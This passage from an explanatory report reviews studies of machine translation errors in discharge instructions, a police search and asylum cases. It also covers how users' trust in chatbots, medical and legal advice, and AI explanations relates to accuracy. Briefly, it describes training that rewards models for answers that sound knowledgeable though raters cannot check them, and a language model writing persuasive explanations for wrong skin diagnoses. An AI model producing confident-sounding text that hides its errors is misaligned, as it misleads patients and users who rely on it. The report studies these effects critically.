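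This is encouraging, but the Boston graders had no human translations to score alongside Claude's. In Seattle, 12% of the professionally translated Spanish instructions had an impactful error. Claude may have done better in Boston than paid translators did in Seattle, or the Boston graders may have been more lenient. Including a few dozen human translations in the Boston set would have helped to show which explanation was right.

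Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency instructions written for particular patients. Both tools got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. Accuracy was lower in Russian, at about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, according to *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026). At most 6% of the complete instruction sets contained an error that could harm a patient.

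Wu and colleagues' own experiment was much smaller. Emergency physicians in Massachusetts wrote four instructions of 65 to 109 words, based on real ones. The September 2024 public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate translated each into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one professional medical translator per language graded the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced three potentially harmful translations out of 12, two in Albanian and one in Portuguese. ChatGPT-4 produced none, but 12 harmless translations are far too few to show that a tool is safe.

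Some researchers report average ratings instead of counting errors. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) recruited 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to grade translations of 20 real instructions from a children's hospital. On a five-point scale for overall quality, GPT-4o's Armenian translations averaged 2.4, while the professionals' averaged 3.6. The Bengali averages were nearly equal, at 3.6 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for the professionals. These averages help compare translators, but they don't show how many of the translations were dangerous.

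### Why the headline rates differ

A single percentage means little by itself, as the Vietnamese results show. In Seattle, 82% of the program's Vietnamese instructions contained an impactful error, while the translator in Massachusetts found no potential harm in any of the 12 Vietnamese texts. Google Translate, also mainly a dedicated translation system, produced four of those 12.

Length explains part of the gap, because the typical Seattle text was nearly three times as long and had more room for error. The way the English was written probably mattered too. The Massachusetts physicians wrote their instructions for the study and colleagues refined them, whereas the Seattle researchers used instructions the hospital had actually sent home. Carreras Tartak and colleagues point out that real instructions can contain typing and dictation errors, missing information and needlessly technical terms.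 Tests on cleaner text may therefore overstate the software's accuracy. For example, *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) used 20 common phrases, and a 2024 comparison described by the American Academy of Pediatrics used 20 standardized instructions.

People scoring the same translation can disagree widely about its quality. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) asked eight radiologists in Heidelberg to grade the same 30 machine translations of German radiology reports. The radiologists' agreement was 0.078, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their corrected versions of the reports were still very similar, partly because they shared the text that needed no correction. The radiologists could apparently see much the same mistakes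 and still disagree about whether those mistakes made a report "poor" or "good". Any failure rate that counts scores below a cut-off depends on such judgments.

The definition of harm varies too. In Massachusetts, the translators marked a text as potentially harmful if it left an acronym unexplained or used medical jargon that a patient might not know. By that standard, a faithful translation of a confusing English sentence can count as harmful. The Seattle scorers judged errors against the English, so a translation as confusing as its source might have passed.

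### From a sentence to a whole document

The largest differences come from the choice of unit. If software gets each sentence right with probability *a*, and errors occur independently, the chance that a text of *n* sentences contains at least one wrong sentence is

P(at least one error) = 1 − *a*ⁿ.

At about 15 words per sentence, the Massachusetts texts had around six sentences, a Seattle text of median length would have 16, and the longest Seattle text would have 78.

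| Accuracy per sentence | 6 sentences | 16 sentences | 78 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 81% | over 99% |
| 98% | 11% | 28% | 79% |
| 99.5% | 3% | 8% | 32% |

Translation software with 90% accuracy would leave at least one error in four out of five median-length leaflets. It would need 99.5% accuracy to reduce that to one in 12.

Most of the wrong sentences are harmless, so although about a tenth of the sentences in Kong and colleagues' tests were inaccurate, no more than 6% of the instruction sets were potentially harmful. If each set had 16 sentences, a 6% rate would correspond to about one harmful sentence in 260. Someone who checked 100 sentences would then have a two-in-three chance of finding no harmful errors, and might conclude that the software never makes them.

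The formula somewhat overstates the share of documents with errors, because errors cluster. A program that gets a term wrong is likely to get it wrong each time the term appears, and one long document may contain many errors that would otherwise have been spread across several short ones. In Seattle, the instructions had 4.4 sections on average, so independent errors in 41% of the Vietnamese sections would have affected about 90% of the instructions, compared with the actual figure of 82%.

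Clustering also affects the Spanish comparison. The program and the professionals each had ten bad sections, but the professionals' were in four documents and the program's were in eight. Twice as many families would therefore have received a leaflet with an impactful error from the program, although with such small numbers the difference may not hold up in a larger sample.

### Speech in the clinic, and software from 2026

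*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) tested spoken translation on 14 passages from recordings of doctors talking to outpatients, including the "ums" and half-finished sentences. In early 2026, an investigator read each passage to Google Translate's voice mode on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. Qualified medical interpreters translated the same passages from the original recordings. Other translators put everything back into English, and two researchers compared the results with what the doctors had said. A clinician who did not know which versions came from the app then judged whether the errors mattered medically.

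By this judgment, 28 of the app's 84 passages (33%) were clinically wrong, compared with four of the interpreters' 84 (5%). In one passage, "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who followed the second version might skip treatment on days when they needed it.

The rate for each language is based on only 14 passages. The published table lists eight clinically wrong Burmese passages but only four linguistically wrong ones, which is hard to reconcile with the procedure, since the clinician reviewed only passages that already had a linguistic error. In the main coding, one researcher judged the app and the other judged the interpreters, so a difference in how strict they were could be mistaken for a difference between the app and the interpreters. The translation back into English may also have added mistakes.

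This was also not a live conversation. In a consultation, a confused patient can ask the doctor to repeat something, which would catch some of the garbled passages but probably not the fluent mistranslations. The format also limited the interpreters, who could not ask the doctor what he meant.

In the Heidelberg study, Seibold and colleagues used the translation service DeepL in January 2026 to translate 310 written reports from German into English, a language pair with plenty of training material for software. Across all their evaluations, the radiologists rated 65% of the translations good or excellent and 11% poor or unusable. One error turned *Mehrsklerosierung*, which means increased hardening of tissue, into "multiple sclerosis", a natural English phrase for a different disease.

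The Heidelberg team also tested 51 other translation set-ups, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4, by measuring how closely their wording matched the radiologists' corrected texts. GPT-5.1 came closest, scoring 61.5 out of 100, while the radiologists' corrected versions scored 85.8 against one another. The corrected texts had all started as DeepL translations, so another system could lose points for a correct sentence that DeepL would have phrased differently. The scores therefore cannot be read as error rates.

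None of these studies gives an error rate for a general language model released in 2026. Publication is slow. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* appeared in April 2026 but tested GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all released in 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but a hospital cannot estimate from the old figures how many fewer, or in which languages.

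Product rankings don't reliably carry over from one study to another either. ChatGPT-4 scored highest in Massachusetts, but in *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026), experts who graded five reports ranked Gemini first, DeepSeek close behind and ChatGPT last.

### Why some languages fare worse

A translation model learns largely from existing text in the languages concerned, especially documents that people have translated. If "catheter" appears beside its Spanish equivalent in thousands of medical leaflets, the model can learn the pairing in many contexts. If the Somali material contains the word only a few times, the model is more likely to substitute a more common word with a related meaning. Accuracy depends on the amount of usable digital text, which Brewster and colleagues note can be small even for a language with many speakers.

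To adapt the translation program, the Seattle hospital's team could draw on 1,917 translated patient documents in Spanish from its archive, but only 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Simplified Chinese. The vendor had not enabled adaptation for Somali. In a small trial, staff preferred the adapted program only in Vietnamese, even though Spanish had more documents, so the hospital used the standard version for the other languages.

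Earlier software was weak in some of the same languages. *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) found that Google Translate got 92% of Spanish sentences and 81% of Chinese sentences right. Native speakers who judged 20 translated phrases for Taira and colleagues (2021) found 94% accurate in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. Armenian was still among the least accurate languages when Brewster and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a later and different kind of system. In the 2024 comparison of standardized instructions, both kinds of software did badly in Haitian Creole, with potentially significant error rates of 33% for ChatGPT and 23% for Google Translate, compared with 8% for professional translators (Medical Xpress, 2024).

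Scarcity of text is only part of the explanation. Chinese text is plentiful online, but the Seattle program still failed on half of the Chinese sections, perhaps because Chinese grammar differs so much from English. Bengali is considered underrepresented, yet GPT-4o matched the professionals in it. Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the weak Russian results to clinicians' complicated sentences, not to the language's rarity. That explanation holds only if the sentences for translation into Russian were harder than the others, or if hard sentences cause more trouble in Russian. A hospital can't safely infer the error rate for a language from how common it is, so it has to test translation in that language.

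Languages with little translated text often also have few people who could catch the errors. A language with few local speakers will tend to have fewer bilingual nurses, interpreters and relatives who also read English well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bilingual employee checks half of a hospital's Spanish leaflets but only 5% of its Somali ones, and corrects every error in them. At the Seattle rates, about three in every 100 Spanish sections would reach families with an impactful error, compared with 87 in every 100 Somali sections. Somali sections were nearly 14 times as likely as Spanish ones to contain such an error before checking, and would be about 26 times as likely afterward.

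This compares the risk per leaflet. Spanish could still account for more bad sections in total, because it is so widely spoken in the United States. In this hospital, that would happen before any checking if staff issued more than about 14 Spanish leaflets for every Somali one. A manager who wanted to reduce the total number of errors might then concentrate on Spanish and leave Somali families with leaflets that almost always contain an error.

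Professional help can be less dependable in these languages too. In the voice study, interpreters got four passages clinically wrong, and three of those came from the only Amharic interpreter. Feinberg and colleagues caution that this may reflect that person, the local workforce or the method, and it would be unfair to judge other Amharic interpreters by it. A clinic with only one available interpreter has no other interpreter to compare that person with.

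### A police search, an arrest and an asylum claim

Outside hospitals, a translation error tends to be discovered when a dispute leads someone who reads both languages to check the translation. These cases can show that harm happens, but not how often, because they leave out the errors that nobody disputed.

In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal judge in Kansas excluded evidence from a car search because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to. A state trooper had stopped the driver, who spoke little English, and used Google Translate to ask for permission to search his car. The driver appeared to agree, and the trooper found drugs. At the hearing, interpreters explained how the software could mislead. It translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which literally means "Can I look for the car?"

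The court ruled that machine translation was not good enough to secure valid consent on that occasion, which leaves open whether the driver would have refused a correctly translated request. The error was also discovered in unusually favourable conditions, because a defence lawyer had every reason to question the exchange and interpreters could explain it to the court.

In 2017 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank over a mistranslated Facebook post. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". Police questioned him and released him some hours later, when they realized the mistake. According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. An officer who read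 Arabic could have prevented the arrest in a few seconds. Facebook acknowledged the error and apologized.

Asylum cases are harder to verify because the files are usually confidential. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported on a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan whose claim a US court had denied. She had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement seemed to say that others were with her. A translator who later reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we". This does not prove that the error harmed her case, because the account comes from the translator who worked on it, and outsiders cannot check what else the judge considered.

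The danger it describes is still credible. Asylum officers and judges compare an applicant's statements from different occasions, and may treat a contradiction as a sign of lying. Translation errors can create contradictions, and a longer statement is more likely to contain an error. At 98% accuracy per sentence, a statement of 78 sentences would have a 79% chance of containing at least one, though most errors would not contradict anything. When one does, the applicant appears to have changed her story, and neither a judge who reads no Pashto nor an applicant who reads no English can tell that the software caused the discrepancy.

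## How trust comes apart from accuracy

If a translation program gets 5% of leaflets wrong, the share of families who receive a wrong leaflet may not be 5%, because the nurse who hands them out may hold some back. The nurse's wariness lowers the share of wrong leaflets among those handed out only if the nurse is more likely to hold back a wrong leaflet than a right one. In several experiments, non-experts were hardly more wary of wrong outputs than of right ones.

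### Accepting right and wrong answers

Suppose a system is right with probability *a*, and a user accepts its right answers at a rate *r* and its wrong answers at a rate *w*. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − *a*) × *w* / (*a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*).

If a program with 95% accuracy translates 1,000 leaflets, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Five nurses with different habits would then get these results:

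| Nurse's habits | Right leaflets handed over | Wrong leaflets handed over | Share of handed-over leaflets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 98% of right and 90% of wrong leaflets | 931 | 45 | 4.6% |
| Accepts 98% of right and 20% of wrong leaflets | 931 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Accepts 98% of all leaflets | 931 | 49 | 5.0% |
| Accepts 50% of all leaflets | 475 | 25 | 5.0% |
| Accepts 10% of all leaflets | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |

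The program gets 5% of its leaflets wrong. The nurse who stops one wrong leaflet in ten barely lowers that error rate, while the nurse who stops eight in ten cuts it by more than three quarters and accepts just as many of the right leaflets. When nurses accept right and wrong leaflets at the same rate, 5% of the leaflets they accept are wrong, whether they accept almost all of them or almost none.

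The nurse who accepts half of all leaflets hands over fewer wrong ones than the nurse who accepts 98%, but only because she hands over fewer leaflets. She also makes 475 families wait for an interpreter even though their leaflet was correct. Each leaflet she hands over still has a one-in-20 chance of being wrong.

The result is easier to see if the formula gives the odds that an accepted answer is wrong:

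odds of error = ((1 − *a*) / *a*) × (*w* / *r*).

The fraction (1 − *a*)/*a* depends only on the system, and *w*/*r* only on the user. The user's overall level of trust does not affect the share of errors in the outputs they accept. If a course on the dangers of AI halves both of a nurse's acceptance rates, *w*/*r* stays the same, and so does the share of errors in what she hands over. To reduce that share, the course would have to lower *w* by a larger factor than *r*.

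### What readers make of a model's explanation

Users of a language model usually see only its text, although the model also computes numbers that indicate how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it gives to the letter it picks can serve as its confidence in the answer. For short trivia answers, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Chatbots don't normally display these probabilities. The 301 participants saw each question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Each participant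 judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, all now old models.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|.

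Suppose a reader is 90% confident in each of 40 answers and 70% confident in each of another 60, and 60% of the answers in each group are right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.18.

The researchers measured discrimination with the "area under the curve" (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

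Readers' calibration was also much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy. That overestimate partly reflects the choice of questions, which the researchers spread over all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who had seen a chatbot do better in everyday use would have overestimated it here, even with a fair idea of its usual accuracy. But the choice of questions would not explain why readers were hardly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

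Discrimination this weak makes little difference in the acceptance model. If confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a reader with an AUC of 0.59 who accepts 90% of wrong answers will accept about 95% of right ones. With a 95% accurate system, 4.8% of the answers they accept will be wrong. A reader who could see the model's own confidence, with an AUC of 0.75, could accept the same share of right answers but only 74% of wrong ones, which would reduce the error rate among accepted answers to 4.0%. Even this gain is modest, because both readers still accept nearly every answer. If they accepted only half of the right answers, their error rates would be 3.8% and 1.8%.

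Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones were typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. Some participants saw answers with no explanation, only a statement of the model's confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

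The researchers suggest that training may encourage this kind of text. Developers often train a model to give the answers that human raters prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. A rater who cannot check an answer may therefore reward the model for answers that sound knowledgeable.

The model's wording also affected readers' confidence, which was lowest when the model wrote that it was not sure, higher when it wrote that it was "somewhat sure" and highest when it wrote that it was "sure". This wording did not depend on the model's real confidence, so the researchers simulated a model that reports its confidence accurately by keeping only the cases in which the wording happened to match. In those cases, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved.

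Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful did not give them the knowledge to find a better one. A nurse with a doubtful leaflet is better off if she can call an interpreter, but the experiment gave participants no comparable option. If no interpreter is available, an honest warning leaves her to choose between a leaflet she doubts and no leaflet.

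### Bad medical advice that people believed, and some they didn't

Studies of medical answers disagree about how well the public can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3. Four physicians graded the GPT-3 answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

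In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers to be valid. They also said they would be about as likely to follow the low-accuracy advice as the rest. If readers judged all of GPT-3's answers at these rates, 42% of the ones they considered valid would be low in accuracy, compared with 44% of all its answers.

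However, an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" even if no physician called it inaccurate. The physicians rated whether each answer was accurate as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the low group. Some of the low-accuracy answers that participants accepted may therefore have been incomplete or debatable rather than wrong.

The doctors' answers scored low even though physicians who didn't know the source rated them about as accurate as the AI's. Participants found the doctors' answers harder to understand. For example, one doctor's advice on taping fingers to prevent injury contained several typing errors. As with translations, readers may have taken clear writing as evidence of correct content.

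GPT-3 dates from 2020, and a current model would give fewer bad answers. Shekar and colleagues expect readers to have the same difficulty with newer models. This is plausible because the difficulty comes from what readers know, but their experiment did not test it. The participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and people who have the illness may know more about it or read more carefully.

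Participants did much better in Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. In August 2025, 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, read ten accurate and five inaccurate chatbot answers about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's high fever. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants agreed that an accurate answer was accurate, but only 11% to 36% agreed that an inaccurate one was accurate.

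The worst-rated answer told the user to ignore heartburn because it is never dangerous. The inaccurate answer that fooled the most people blamed a headache with disturbed vision on eye strain or dehydration. That mistake is more believable because both can cause headaches and the advice to rest and drink water sounds sensible.

Denecke and Gabarron also compared confident with tentative wording, and answers with and without a disclaimer. Neither made a consistent difference. People rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale, and the confidently worded answers averaged 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0. Accurate answers averaged 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0, so people seem to have rated advice as more confident when it made sense to them. The share who would seek a second opinion ranged from about 50% to nearly 90% with a disclaimer, and from about 40% to nearly 90% without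 one.

Differences between the studies may explain why Steyvers and colleagues found a strong effect of wording. Their models opened with a plain statement such as "I am not sure", while some of the tentative medical answers only added a "probably". Their participants also knew little about the questions and had few other clues, whereas someone with their own ideas about chest pain has less need to go by the chatbot's tone.

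The two medical studies probably differ largely because they involved different kinds of error. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice that either matched common expectations or was accurate but surprising. One surprising answer recommended acid reflux treatment to someone with chest discomfort whose circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. People found the expected advice more credible, and the difference was larger for chest discomfort than for a question about diet and cholesterol.

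If people judge advice by whether it fits what they already believe, they will reject the claim that heartburn is never dangerous but accept a plausible mistake by GPT-3. They will also reject some correct advice because it surprises them. Such people have a low *w* for absurd errors and a high *w* for believable ones, so a single measure of how well they tell correct advice from incorrect advice depends on the mix of errors in the test.

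The design of Denecke and Gabarron's survey also made the errors easier to catch. The answers came in a fixed order, and if their numbering follows that order, each inaccurate answer came right after an accurate one about the same complaint, so participants could compare the two. A patient with only one chatbot answer can't make that comparison. Participants also knew that a chatbot had written every answer, while those in Shekar and colleagues' main experiment did not know the source. Denecke and Gabarron judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, so they may have picked errors that were obvious to people without medical training.

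### Legal advice from a chatbot or a lawyer

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference for AI text in law, but only when people did not know the source. Participants in the United Kingdom read advice on 18 traffic, planning and property cases, half of it written by ChatGPT-4o and half by lawyers. For each case, they rated on a nine-point scale whether they would feel confident acting on the advice.

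The 50 people who did not know who had written each piece of legal advice rated their willingness to act on it at an average of 7.23 for the AI's advice and 6.74 for the lawyers'. With 78 new participants, the averages were 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 people knew who had written each piece, and their ratings of 7.42 for the AI and 7.30 for the lawyers did not differ significantly. This last result is closer to ordinary life, because people who open a chatbot know they are using one. It suggests that people are about as willing to act on a chatbot's legal advice as on a lawyer's.

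In a further experiment, 110 people tried to tell the AI's advice from the lawyers'. They did slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59. But even if they had recognized who wrote the advice, they could not have told from that whether it was right.

The ratings don't show that people relied on bad advice either, because the experiments measured willingness to act on the advice, not whether it was correct. Some of the published answers conflict, though. In one case, a man got stuck on a speed bump and received a ticket under what his child called section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and said the section forbids causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which forbids breaking a traffic order for a particular road. If the lawyer was right, the man's defence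 should start with whether there was such an order.

ChatGPT's answer contains no sign of this problem. It is tidy, cites a section, and calls the law by the same name as the person who asked. The lawyer's answer first questions whether the father was driving a car, because the child had written that he "rode" over the bump. A reader may find this less reassuring, although checking the facts is part of good legal advice.

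The comparison was not entirely fair to the lawyers. They gave brief answers without pay and could not ask the client anything, whereas in practice a lawyer could have asked to see the ticket.

### Errors that count as successes

People adjust their reliance on a system when they can see it fail. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams. Participants watched the tool make ten attempts and compared each result with a sketch of the intended diagram. They were randomly assigned to see one, three or five failures, and then saw a summary that included the percentage of errors.

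Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Since the bid didn't affect the price, the best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth. The bid is therefore a better measure of reliance than a statement about trust, because it indicates how far a person is willing to rely on the tool when money is at stake.

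The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Between one error and five, bids fell by only six cents, while the tool's average value fell by 20 cents, from $0.45 (a 90% chance of winning $0.50) to $0.25 (a 50% chance). Participants had some reason to be cautious throughout, since they would have to write their own instructions for the tool, and these might not work as well as the ones they had seen. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference to the bids.

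These were ideal conditions for learning from errors. Anyone with the sketch beside them could see that an arrow was missing, and the researchers counted the failures for the participants. A nurse who hands out translated leaflets can't make such a comparison, and nobody counts the errors for her. If she hears nothing more about a wrong leaflet, her experience is the same as with a correct one.

Suppose she notices a share *c* of the wrong leaflets. The accuracy she observes is then

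1 − (1 − *a*) × *c*.

A program that is 95% accurate will seem 96% accurate to a nurse who notices 80% of its errors, and 99% accurate to one who notices 20%. The worse a nurse is at spotting errors, the more accurate the program seems to her. Using it for longer doesn't correct this impression. After 1,000 leaflets, a nurse who notices one error in five will have seen about ten errors and 990 apparent successes, and will feel she has good evidence that the program is 99% accurate.

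This means that switching to a more accurate system can leave more errors in use. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital replaces an old program with a new one that makes fewer but less visible mistakes:

| | Wrong outputs | Share of errors that users catch | Errors that users see | Errors left after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old program | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% |
| New program | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

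Users miss 60% more errors with the new program than with the old one, even though they see only a tenth as many and would naturally conclude that it is far safer. The error rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, but the share of errors that users miss has risen from 20% to 80%, so uncaught errors have risen from 1% to 1.6% of outputs. If users still caught only 20% of errors, the new program's error rate would have to be below 1.25% to leave fewer uncaught errors than the old one. If they caught 60%, a 2% error rate would leave uncaught errors in only 0.8% of outputs.

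Detection can fall because the remaining errors are harder to see, for example when a program stops producing nonsense words but still drops sentences. It can also fall because people check less often. A nurse who has seen very few errors has less reason to ask a bilingual colleague to check a translated leaflet. With fewer checks, she will see even fewer errors, which seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary.

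*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) offers some evidence from three rounds of data collection on people's problem-solving. As participants used AI more, they became less confident that they could verify its answers. The gap between their believed and actual performance also widened, particularly on complex problems. This does not prove that using AI more caused these changes, but they are the opposite of what one would expect if practice alone taught people when to doubt an AI system.

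### Overestimating one's own work with AI

Users who cannot see the system's errors also have trouble judging the work they produce with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT's help. Dolan (2025) reports in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* that participants thought they had got about 17 right on average, but had actually got about 13. They still did about three points better than an earlier group who took the same test without AI.

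The help therefore did improve people's results, but they overestimated by how much. Their confidence in individual answers was high whether the answers were right or wrong, so it was of little use in deciding which of the 20 to reconsider. Most people pasted the question into the chat and accepted the answer. ChatGPT alone scored higher than the people using it, who sometimes rejected its right answers or accepted its wrong ones.

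A second experiment with 452 people added a group without AI and a bonus for estimating one's score correctly. People with AI still overestimated their scores, so lack of effort is a less likely explanation. People overestimate themselves without AI too, but in that group the error was largest among those who did worst. With AI, strong and weak performers overestimated by similar amounts. One possible reason is that struggling with a logic problem gives people a hint that their answer may be wrong. ChatGPT produces explanations as easily for hard problems as for easy ones, so its users lose that hint.

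Participants who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately. People can know in general how language models work, and that they make mistakes, without being able to tell which of 20 answers is wrong. However, the researchers required everyone to use ChatGPT on every problem, and people who choose when to use it may judge it better. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says problems this demanding are typical of what people now give to AI.

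Help during practice can also mislead people about what they could do without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites research in which learners who practised with support tended to overestimate their understanding when tested without it. In one example, students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model later did worse in an exam without it, but did not recognize that they had done worse.

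### When the question leaves out what matters

In the acceptance model, a system's accuracy is a fixed number, but the accuracy a user gets also depends on what they tell the system. In a trial in *Nature Medicine*, members of the public consulted AI chatbots about medical situations described to them. They then identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next, such as whether to go to the emergency room (Riddle (2026), *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*).

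These figures are low for systems that have sometimes matched or outperformed physicians in studies of diagnostic reasoning. On their own, they don't show that the chatbots did harm, because that depends on how well people would have decided without them. In the diagnostic studies, researchers typically give the model a complete case description. Patients have to write their own, and Andrew Bean, one of the trial's researchers, told Riddle that people don't know what they are supposed to tell the model. Doctors learn to ask about symptoms that a patient may not have thought worth mentioning.

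Two participants in the trial described the same life-threatening condition in slightly different ways. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other left out that phrase, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and staying at home. That advice might have been reasonable for the headache the second participant described. The error arose in the exchange between participant and chatbot, and someone who read only their conversation might not have noticed it.

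In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gives the right advice in 95% of cases when the patient's description is complete, but in only 50% when a decisive symptom is missing. If 60% of patients mention that symptom, the advice is right in 77% of cases overall (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5). If patients accept right and wrong advice at the same rate, 23% of the advice they act on is wrong, although a test with complete descriptions would show an error rate of only 5%.

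Patients can't easily catch this kind of error. The person who didn't mention how bad the headache was presumably didn't know that it mattered, so they had no reason to notice that the chatbot hadn't considered it. Reading the answer more carefully wouldn't have helped, because the answer fitted the question they had asked. A chatbot that asked how this headache compared with earlier ones might have got the missing fact. Some participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey wanted chatbots to ask such questions before giving advice.

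Chatbots can also misjudge emergencies when they have complete information. In another study Riddle describes, the researchers supplied the medical scenarios themselves, and the chatbot treated 52% of the emergencies as less serious than they were. Girish Nadkarni, a co-author, said that ChatGPT got textbook emergencies right but had trouble judging how long a patient could safely wait. A spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, objected that this study did not reflect how people actually use the product. The company also said that the *Nature Medicine* trial had used an older version and that it had since corrected some of the problems. A newer model may well ask better questions. But because a test on complete case descriptions leaves out the step where the headache patient went wrong, researchers would need another trial with members of the public to show that the newer model helps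 patients.

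## What expertise changes and what it does not

Medical knowledge should help a doctor notice when an AI system's diagnosis is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) tested this with members of the public and primary care physicians. Wrong AI diagnoses misled the public but hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead researcher's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall, but the physicians' results are less clear than that suggests. Lawyers who cite invented cases in court filings also show that people who could easily catch an error don't always look for it.

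### Skin photographs and four kinds of AI help

In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training read a short guide to telling harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person then decided which of the two was shown in each of 12 photographs. The researchers chose the photographs so that an AI model classified ten of each person's 12 correctly and two incorrectly.

Everyone saw the model's diagnoses, in one of four forms assigned at random:

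- the diagnosis and a confidence figure, with no explanation
- a heat map of the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the model
- similar photographs with the same diagnosis
- a written explanation by a language model, GPT-4V

The image model made the diagnosis. The researchers then gave that diagnosis to GPT-4V, right or wrong, and asked it to explain the reasons. When the image model mistook a mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V therefore argued for melanoma.

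Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without AI to 75.8% with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each form of help.

| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

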